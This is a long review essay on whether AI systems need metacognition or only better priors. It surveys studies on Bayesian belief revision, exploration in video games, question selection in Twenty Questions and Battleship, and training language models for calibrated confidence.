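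Metareasoning has a similar difficulty, because it takes time to work out whether another minute's thought is worthwhile, and more time to decide whether to work that out. At some point a system has to rely on a rule that takes little computation and that it doesn't examine, though it could learn that rule. Binz and colleagues suggest using meta-learning to produce learners that make the best use of limited computation, an approach known as resource rationality. So a system with limited computing power needs good habits of thinking as well as good beliefs, but it might acquire both in the same training.

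Missing hypotheses are a harder problem. Suppose a player considers only two rules for a moving cell, that it goes left half of the time or that it goes left 60 percent of the time, and at first thinks them equally likely. The cell actually goes left 90 percent of the time. After 20 moves, 18 of them to the left, Bayes' rule makes the player 94 percent sure of the 60 percent rule. But if that rule were true, 18 or more moves to the left would occur in only about one in 280 sets of 20 moves. The player has become confident in a rule that fits badly because the only alternative considered fits even worse.

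To notice this, the player has to check whether any of its hypotheses would have led it to expect what it saw. It then has to invent a new one. Neither step is part of Bayes' rule. Starting with more hypotheses would not fully solve the problem, because every practical prior leaves something out. In principle, a prior could cover every world that a computer could simulate by giving some probability to every possible computer program, but no real system can calculate with such a prior.

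### Arguments that metacognition is a separate need

Some researchers go further and argue that some problems have no right prior. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, list seven ways a problem can be intractable. These include problems where nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities that aren't arbitrary, situations far outside one's experience, and processes that keep changing. Johnson and colleagues think people handle such problems with simple rules of thumb and stories about causes. But these often conflict, so people also need metacognition to seek missing information, choose between strategies and check whether the result makes sense. In one of their examples, an eminent cardiologist has to decide whether to trust her own judgement or that of a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better.

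Some items on the list are less of a problem for priors than they seem. A player can have a prior that gives the rules a 1 percent chance of changing at each step, and can use Bayes' rule to detect a change. This would fail only if the changes followed no pattern that the player had considered. Problems with an unknown set of outcomes are a better example of a difficulty for priors, because the prior is missing hypotheses.

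Johnson and colleagues also doubt that ordinary training can teach metacognition, because it usually rewards a model's output rather than the reasoning behind it, so a model may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest first training models to recognise which strategy a situation calls for, and then to carry it out. The insect example is evidence against the strongest form of their argument, since a network can learn something very close to Bayes' rule when it is scored only on its predictions. Johnson and colleagues accept that rewarding outputs may indirectly select for sound strategies, but they still worry that it is hard to find out which strategies a model has learned. That worry applies equally to good priors.

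They are also unsure how much of human metacognition an AI would need. Much of it may have evolved to save effort, and a machine with plenty of computing power might do better to use more computation. They argue that language models struggle with metacognition because they write one word at a time without explicit planning. That argument is weaker now than when they last revised the paper in May 2025, because models that also write one word at a time have since learned whole games with fewer actions than people.

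Liu and van der Schaar consider what happens after a system has learned its habits. They call metacognitive learning intrinsic if the agent itself decides what and how to learn, and extrinsic if people have fixed this in advance. A fixed procedure can fail when the tasks change or when the agent outgrows it. For example, a system that learns from its own correct answers will stop improving once it can produce answers it can't check. A fixed prior or a fixed habit of exploring could fail for the same reasons.

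Liu and van der Schaar's best example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. Voyager keeps track of its skills and chooses its own next task, and it learned more than a version that followed a curriculum written by experts. But it always learns the same way, by writing and saving short programs. Its advantage may also come from prior knowledge, since a language model trained on text about Minecraft can already suggest roughly which tools to make first. They compare three systems that differ in many ways besides their metacognition, and they say the hypothesis still needs rigorous study. The word "require" in their title is therefore too strong.

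A related paper, *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025), helps show how much of metacognition might be ordinary learning. It describes AI agents that compete for jobs. An agent doesn't know exactly how capable it is, but it can find out by running tests on itself, which uses resources. It updates its belief about its ability after each test, just as the biologist updates beliefs about insects. In this model, self-assessment is Bayesian learning about the agent itself. Discovering a new strategy is different because it adds options that the agent didn't know it had. A planner that chooses among a fixed set of actions can't do this, however good its prior.

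Steyvers and Peters make a more practical argument: metacognition directs people's effort to what they don't yet know, so better metacognition could make AI systems more curious and more efficient learners. They compare this to active learning, in which a program selects the training examples likely to improve it most. The comparison may count against treating metacognition as a separate capability, because these programs work with ordinary statistical uncertainty and no model of their own thinking.

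In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties, listing metacognition separately from others such as memory, learning and reasoning. They predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The framework describes what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system that got good results entirely from its priors would score as well on metacognition as one with a separate mechanism for monitoring itself.

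The framework also separates the three skills that Warrier and colleagues grouped together. Burnell and colleagues treat a system that can recall what it knows but fails to update it as having a failure of learning, and they place planning under executive functions. They acknowledge that the faculties overlap, that good tests of metacognition are scarce, and that nobody has shown how each faculty relates to real-world performance. The inclusion of metacognition in the list is therefore only a hypothesis that it is important.

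### Experiments that remove one ingredient

Better evidence comes from experiments that remove either the prior or the exploration and leave everything else unchanged. To remove people's priors, Dubey and colleagues built a video game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then changed how the game looked or, in one version, how its ladders worked. The goal and the shortest route to it stayed the same. For each version, they recruited 120 people who hadn't seen any other version and told them nothing about the goal.

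| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
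| None of these visual cues | 20 | 40 |

The changes also affected how people explored. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did. Without any of the visual cues, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty, because players had at most 30 minutes and many gave up.

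The new versions might have been harder to look at, so Dubey and colleagues also tested a learning program that started with no knowledge of the world. The full game was too difficult for it, but in a smaller game it did equally well with and without most of the cues. It got worse only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network inherently tends to treat similar images similarly.

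This is strong evidence that good exploration depends heavily on priors. The players presumably had the same general ability to test ideas in every version, but it helped them little when they couldn't tell what to test. Even so, in an earlier comparison with a simpler game, people needed only about 6,500 key presses without familiar pictures and 3,000 with them, while the learning program needed about 4 million either way. Some of people's advantage may come from better habits of inquiry, but we can't tell from this experiment how much, because the players still had many other priors, such as that things fall down and that games have goals.

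Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the opposite and weakened the exploration of a program with an excellent prior. Their program, EMPA, learns a game by working out its rules. It considers only rules that can be written in a particular language for describing video games, the same language used for all 90 games in the study. Its prior therefore fits these games about as well as a prior could, but it still allows more than 10³⁷ possible games with ten kinds of object.

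EMPA explores by making different kinds of object touch and watching what happens. It will carry out a long plan, such as crossing a road full of cars, to find out what an unfamiliar object does. Tsividis and colleagues compared it with 300 people. They measured efficiency as the share of levels a player completes multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. A player who completes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, and one who completes two in the same number of steps scores 0.0008. EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human score in 79 of the 90 games and did better than people in about two thirds. DDQN, a standard learning program without such a prior, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people in 67 games.

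EMPA had two advantages in this comparison: it received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it knew from the start which object it controlled. These advantages don't matter for the next test, which compared EMPA with a weaker version of itself. The weaker version ignored EMPA's exploratory goals and planned only how to win. It also pressed keys at random, all the time at first and later 10 percent of the time. It kept the same prior, rule learning and planner, but failed about as often as DDQN. In many of the games, a player can discover how to win only after completing a long series of steps, which random key presses hardly ever do.

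EMPA's nearly ideal prior was not enough, because its planning was limited. A true Bayes-adaptive planner with the same prior would have worked out that touching unfamiliar objects was worthwhile. EMPA's planner can't, because it plans as if its most likely theory were true, so its designers had to add curiosity as a separate goal. EMPA also failed in many games when Tsividis and colleagues removed the planner's methods for breaking a goal into smaller steps, which shows that exploration wasn't the only essential part.

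EMPA even has some simple metacognition. After each action, it compares the result with its prediction and makes a new plan if the difference matters. It also plans further ahead in stable games than in fast-changing ones. Nobody tested it without these features, so it isn't clear how much they contribute.

### Beliefs about the world and habits of inquiry

The way EMPA explores is hard to separate from its prior. It touches each kind of object once, which works very well if, as its prior assumes, objects affect each other only by contact and always in the same way. If chance plays a part, a single touch could be misleading. When one of its rules fails, EMPA assumes a hidden condition and adds the simplest one that fits. In a partly random world it might therefore keep adding conditions, much as Claude 4 Sonnet kept looking for a pattern in the wandering cell. Tsividis and colleagues think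 they could extend EMPA to handle chance, but they consider it an open question whether their approach would work in worlds that fit its hypotheses less well.

EMPA also waits 15 steps at the start of each new game and 5 at the start of each new level, to see what moves by itself. Its designers built in this rule rather than having EMPA calculate whether waiting would be informative. The AutumnBench models neglected this experiment, which can be run as a habit without any belief about a particular game.

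A trained network stores its beliefs about the world and habits like this one in the same weights, and it has both before a task begins. If "prior" covers both, better priors could do the whole job almost by definition, because a good prior would include the skills that Warrier and colleagues listed. Their claim is more informative if "prior" means only beliefs about the world. In that case, the difference between beliefs and habits should be clearest when the beliefs are wrong.

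Dubey and colleagues' results suggest a way to measure this. People took 4.3 minutes when the objects were plain blocks, which gave no cues to what they were, and 6.1 minutes when the objects had misleading appearances. Researchers could give AI models the same three kinds of game, with familiar, missing and misleading cues. A model that relied mainly on its beliefs would do well with familiar cues and badly with misleading ones, while misleading cues would slow a model with good habits of inquiry, but it would recover. ARC-AGI-3 mostly tests the missing-cue case, because its designers left out recognisable pictures and conventions.

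Even good habits of inquiry depend on assumptions. Repeating an experiment is useful only if the world stays the same long enough, and waiting is useful only if something might happen. But these assumptions hold in far more worlds than the belief that spikes are dangerous, so a skill of inquiry differs from a prior mainly in how widely it applies.

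## Does performance rise when these skills are trained or built in?

In 2025, software that calculated which question to ask next made several language models far better at guessing games. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the same kind of help, apparently because it already asked good questions. Researchers have also trained models to judge their own uncertainty, but this mostly makes the models' confidence more accurate and leaves their answers about as good as before.

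### How to read an intervention

Adding or improving one skill while leaving the model otherwise unchanged can provide the causal evidence that AutumnBench's comparison of people and models lacked. Even then, something other than the skill may have raised the score. Liu and colleagues report that prompting models to reflect on their own thinking can notably improve their reasoning, but a model that reflects also writes more, and the extra computation might explain the gain. The intervention may also supply knowledge along with the skill. Harnesses such as Schema combine several kinds of help, which makes it hard to attribute a gain to any one skill.

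If training makes a model's confidence more accurate without changing its answers, the skill can be trained, but the task didn't depend on it. A gain that appears only on the task used for training may come from learning that task rather than the skill. If a gain shrinks in stronger models, the skill may still be important, because those models may already have it.

### Calculating the best question

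Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested a harness that chooses questions for a language model. Its name refers to Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of picking experiments by their expected information gain. The main test was Twenty Questions, in which the model has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. At each turn, the harness goes through these steps:

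1. It asks the model for a varied list of things the target could be. The model then checks each one against every answer so far, and the harness deletes those that conflict. It treats the rest as equally likely.
2. It asks the model for several questions that would divide this list.
3. For each question and each remaining candidate, it takes the model's probability of each possible answer.
4. It calculates the expected information gain of each question and asks the best one.
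5. It adds the reply to the record and starts again. If only one candidate is left, it guesses.

The calculation in step 4 starts with the uncertainty about the reply and subtracts the part that would remain if the target were known. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century, and the candidates include Barack Obama, Steve Irwin and Elvis Presley. The reply to "Is this person European?" is uncertain (0.97 bits), but knowing the target would make it nearly certain (0.17 bits), so the question is expected to provide 0.80 bits of information about the target. The reply to a question about whether the man prefers thrash metal to death metal is also uncertain (0.89 bits), but knowing that the target is Obama would hardly help to predict it (0.88 bits), so that question is expected to provide only 0.01 bits. A method that looked only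 for unpredictable replies would rate the two questions about equally.

The table gives GPT-4o's success rates in percent, with 100 targets of each kind. It includes versions of the harness with one part changed.

| Version | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asks its own questions | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| GPT-4o reasons before each question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Harness, but GPT-4o picks the question | 70 | 50 | 42 |
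| Harness, but no check against earlier replies | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| Full harness | 93 | 86 | 64 |

The full harness raised the success rate of all six models in the main comparison on all three kinds of target, by about 40 percentage points on average. (The paper's text gives 37.4, perhaps because it counts further pairings of models.) The gains persisted when a different model answered the questions. The harness also improved film recommendations made after five questions about a simulated user's tastes, though models did fairly well without it.

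The third and fifth rows come closest to isolating the effect of how the experiment is chosen. In both, GPT-4o had a checked list of candidates and a set of questions to choose from. In one, GPT-4o judged which question was most informative, and in the other the calculation decided. Using the calculation added 22 to 36 points. GPT-4o could evidently think of good questions but often failed to recognise them.

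The fourth row shows the problem with treating the skills separately. Without the check against earlier replies, the harness still calculated information gain, but it used a list that included candidates the replies had already ruled out. GPT-4o then did much worse on animals and things than it had with no harness. A question that only divides candidates that have already been ruled out provides no new information, so good experiments depend on good belief revision.

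The model generated all the candidates and probabilities, so the harness added no facts about animals or celebrities. It did add a great deal of computation, and the comparison doesn't show how well GPT-4o would have done with the same amount of computation used another way. None of the six models was a reasoning model. Reasoning before each question brought GPT-4o at least a third of the way to the full harness's score, so a model trained to reason might gain less from the harness.

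### Battleship with and without help

*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) included a reasoning model, GPT-5, in its tests on a cooperative version of Battleship. One player, the Captain, has to sink four hidden ships on an eight-by-eight grid. The Captain can fire 40 shots and ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner, the Spotter, who sees the whole board. The team recorded 126 games played by 42 people, then had three models play as Captain on the same boards, always with GPT-5 as Spotter.

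The team's software keeps a large sample of boards that fit what the Captain has seen. It turns each question into a short program and runs it on every board in the sample to count how many give a "yes". The most informative question is one for which the answer is "yes" on half of the boards, by weight. Because the software assumes that one reply in ten is wrong, even that question has an expected yield of 0.531 bits of information instead of a full bit. After each reply, the software gives more weight to the boards that match it.

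Grand and colleagues used these boards to help the Captain in three ways. The software could pick the most informative of several questions the model suggested, pick the shot most likely to hit, or decide whether to ask or shoot. For this last decision, it multiplies the expected chance of a hit after the question by 0.95 and compares the result with the chance of a hit now. If the best shot has a 50 percent chance of hitting and a question would raise that to 55 percent, the software asks, because 0.95 × 0.55 is about 0.52, which is above 0.50. If the question would raise it only to 52 percent, the software shoots.

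The table gives each Captain's targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. People averaged 0.615.

| Help from the software | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
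| Questions, shots and when to ask | 0.764 | 0.782 | not tested |

Better questions alone hardly improved Llama 4 Scout's score in Battleship. The average information gain of its questions almost doubled, from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, compared with 0.351 bits for people's questions. But its score rose by less than 0.03, because it couldn't turn the replies into good shots. A researcher who had tested only this intervention might have concluded that the choice of questions doesn't matter.

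Help with shots made a much bigger difference, but much of this came from knowledge the software supplied. A program that asks no questions and always fires at the square most likely to hold a ship scored 0.614, about the same as people. The software encodes exactly how ships can lie on the board and records every shot, which gives it a nearly perfect world model of the game.

The value of questions is easier to see when every player has that world model. Without questions, the score was 0.614. Llama 4 Scout's own questions raised it to 0.685, and the calculated ones raised it to 0.741. For GPT-4o, the corresponding scores were 0.727 and 0.753. Calculating the best question instead of using the model's own therefore added about 0.03 to 0.06 in this game, a real improvement but a small part of the total.

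GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from help with questions or shots. Without help, its questions provided 0.470 bits of information on average, about as much as the weaker models' calculated questions, and almost none were redundant. Grand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may already use effective versions of these strategies. If so, a model can acquire the skill through ordinary training, which would also fit the later results on ARC-AGI-3.

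With all three kinds of help, Llama 4 Scout beat people in 82 percent of comparisons on the same boards, up from 8 percent, and beat GPT-5 in 67 percent, up from zero, at about 1 percent of GPT-5's cost. However, the player who needed the fewest shots won, and asking questions carried no penalty. The assisted Llama 4 Scout used nearly all of its 15 questions in each game, while people and GPT-5 asked about eight, so some of its advantage probably came from asking more questions rather than better ones.

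The method also worked in the board game Guess Who?, where a player had eight questions and one guess to identify one of 100 characters. Help with both the questions and the final guess raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62 to 90 percent and Llama 4 Scout's from 30 to 72 percent. Here better questions helped on their own, adding 11 percentage points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama 4 Scout, plausibly because comparing a list of characters with eight replies is easier than working out where ships can fit. The team didn't test GPT-5 as a player in this game because of the cost.

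Both methods need a model of the world to calculate with. For Battleship, Grand and colleagues wrote the code that generates possible boards by hand, but they acknowledge that a system might have to learn its model in less tidy settings. Players in AutumnBench and ARC-AGI-3 face that harder problem.

### A reward for honest confidence

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this reward, a model loses nothing by guessing, or by sounding certain about a guess. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence, q, with every answer and used the reward

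R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part they subtract is the Brier score of a single answer.

To see why honest confidence earns the most, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right, a model earns 0.36 on average by stating 60 percent confidence, 0.27 by stating 90 percent, and 0.20 by stating 100 percent. Because p² increases with p, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

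The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect result by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Some other scoring rules would allow this even with the extra reward. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, stated with 60 percent confidence, would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

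The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. Many of the questions were missing one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so some doubt was appropriate. The table compares the new reward with the ordinary one on accuracy (in percent) and expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better).

| Training | Accuracy, same task | ECE, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | ECE, six other tests |
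|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

Compared with ordinary training, the new reward made the model's confidence far more accurate and left its task accuracy about the same. The model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 (chance) under the ordinary reward.

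Calibration also improved on other tests, in subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics, but an ECE of 0.21 is still high. On unfamiliar questions, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. Accuracy on the other tests was about two points higher than with the ordinary reward, but about two points lower when the team repeated the experiment with mathematical training problems. There is therefore no consistent sign that better calibration made the model more accurate.

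Damani and colleagues also tested whether prompting the model to consider its uncertainty was enough to improve its calibration. When they asked the model with ordinary training to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence, its ECE on the trained task fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model with the new training had an ECE of 0.09 even without such an analysis, so good calibration had to be learned, at least in this small model.

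Accurate confidence can improve answers indirectly if something uses it. The team had the model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a simple majority vote over the same number of answers, so extra computation can't explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score also rose in the study by Cao and colleagues when a harness used its confidence ratings to decide what to retry. Better monitoring seems to raise performance mainly when it is paired with some form of control.

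*RL-ARC* (October 2026) also subtracts the Brier score from the reward for a right answer, but it uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", not to raise accuracy by making the model better at judging itself.

### Does trained self-knowledge carry over?

A model could learn to sound suitably unsure about trivia without getting better at judging what it knows. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, tried to rule this out. They asked a model each question twice, in separate chats. In one it answered the question, and in the other it said whether it knew the answer. It earned one point for a right answer and one for correctly judging whether it knew.

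Standard training methods work poorly when a reward depends on two separate chats, so Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights, scored every copy, and adjusted the original's weights towards those of the copies that scored best. They repeated this for many generations.

They measured how well the model's "yes, I know" separated questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong. The measure works like d′, where 0 is no better than chance and about 1 is a moderate ability. Qwen2.5 3B improved from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly higher than GPT-5.2 (0.94) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.95), although those models know far more.

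Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy also rose, from 36 to 51 percent. Better self-knowledge may not have caused this gain, because the training also rewarded correct answers. In the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, self-assessment improved by the same amount, from 0.20 to 0.93, while accuracy fell by one point.

The best test of transfer used facts that the model could not have known before the experiment. The team taught Qwen2.5 1.5B about invented events, then trained its self-assessment only on ordinary trivia. Its ability to tell which invented facts it knew rose from 0.20 to 0.65, while its accuracy on them stayed at about 51 percent. Familiar wording can't easily explain this, because the model had never practised judging itself on these facts. But the share of its yes-or-no judgements that were correct fell from 54 to 49 percent. The model seems to have set its threshold for "yes" in the wrong place, even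 though its judgements had become more informative.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found a clearer limit. They asked GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B each training question several times and noted how often the most common answer came up. For example, if answers that came up eight times in ten were right 70 percent of the time, they trained the model to state about 70 percent confidence in such answers. The training used the model's own most common answers as targets, so it supplied no new facts.

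On new questions of the same kinds, GPT-4.1 mini's ECE fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. Its accuracy changed by only one percentage point, which could be chance, so the gains reflect better self-assessment rather than better answers. The training also saves computation later, because the model can give an estimate in one attempt instead of many.

The benefits carried over to medical and legal questions but were smaller there. However, a model trained to put a number on its confidence did not necessarily get better at saying which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that comparison didn't reliably improve its numerical estimates. If both tasks drew on one general sense of certainty, and training had improved that sense, training on either task should have improved performance on the other. Training on both together brought broader gains,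 but the model may just have learned two separate skills.

These studies trained fairly small or old models. They don't show how much the same training would help the models of late 2026, many of which are still overconfident and so have room to improve.

### Copying an ideal reasoner

In a simple enough task, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, which gives language models a correct example of belief revision to learn from. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained language models to imitate such a program. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three new flights to a user, then sees which one the user prefers. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user gives each of these a fixed weight, which the assistant has to infer.

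Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* reports that, without special training, models often fall back on simple rules in such tasks, like assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues trained a model on the ideal reasoner's recommendations, although the more obvious remedy would be to train it on the flights that users actually chose. The reasoner's recommendations are sometimes wrong, particularly in the early rounds, when it has little information.

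The ideal reasoner can be a better teacher than the right answers, even though it makes mistakes. In the first round, the right answer depends on tastes that the assistant can't yet know, so a model trained on it is partly learning from noise. The ideal reasoner's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, which gives the model a consistent pattern to learn.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Their main model, Gemma 2 9B, agreed with the ideal reasoner 84 percent of the time after learning from it, and 69 percent after learning from users' choices. Without either, its agreement was close to the 33 percent expected by chance. These figures don't show how much better the model's recommendations were for users, because measuring agreement with the ideal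 reasoner favors a model trained to copy it.

Other results suggest that the model had learned more than a set of answers. When it disagreed with the ideal reasoner, it tended to favour the reasoner's second choice. It was also less decisive when the reasoner was less sure, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the model trained on users' choices.

Tsvilodub and colleagues could partly reconstruct each model's "beliefs" about the user's tastes from the activity in its middle layers. These beliefs were closer to the ideal reasoner's in the model that had learned to copy it. The other model's beliefs contained more information than its recommendations used. When the researchers transplanted the better beliefs into this model, its recommendations improved, but not to the level of the model that had copied the reasoner. So learning from the reasoner had improved both the beliefs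 and the way the model acted on them.

A team that included two of the original researchers ran this new test on the original models, which have between 7 and 9 billion parameters each, so it doesn't show whether stronger models would benefit. Some of them may not need this kind of training, since Gemma 4 31B matched an exact Bayesian program in ProteinWorld by reasoning alone. Overreaction to evidence may be a more useful target for training. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted to biological evidence, while in the same study a Qwen3 model trained for the task made updates of nearly the right size.

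Qiu and colleagues conclude that models can generalise the reasoning skills they learn in this way to new domains. Transfer is especially important here because a model that copies the ideal reasoner may absorb its assumptions along with the habit of updating. The reasoner is built with information about which four features can matter and how they combine, and it assumes that a user's tastes never change. Researchers could test for this problem with a user who stops caring about price after the third round. A model that had learned only to imitate the reasoner would keep giving the early choices full weight, while one that had learned to revise its beliefs more generally would start to discount them.
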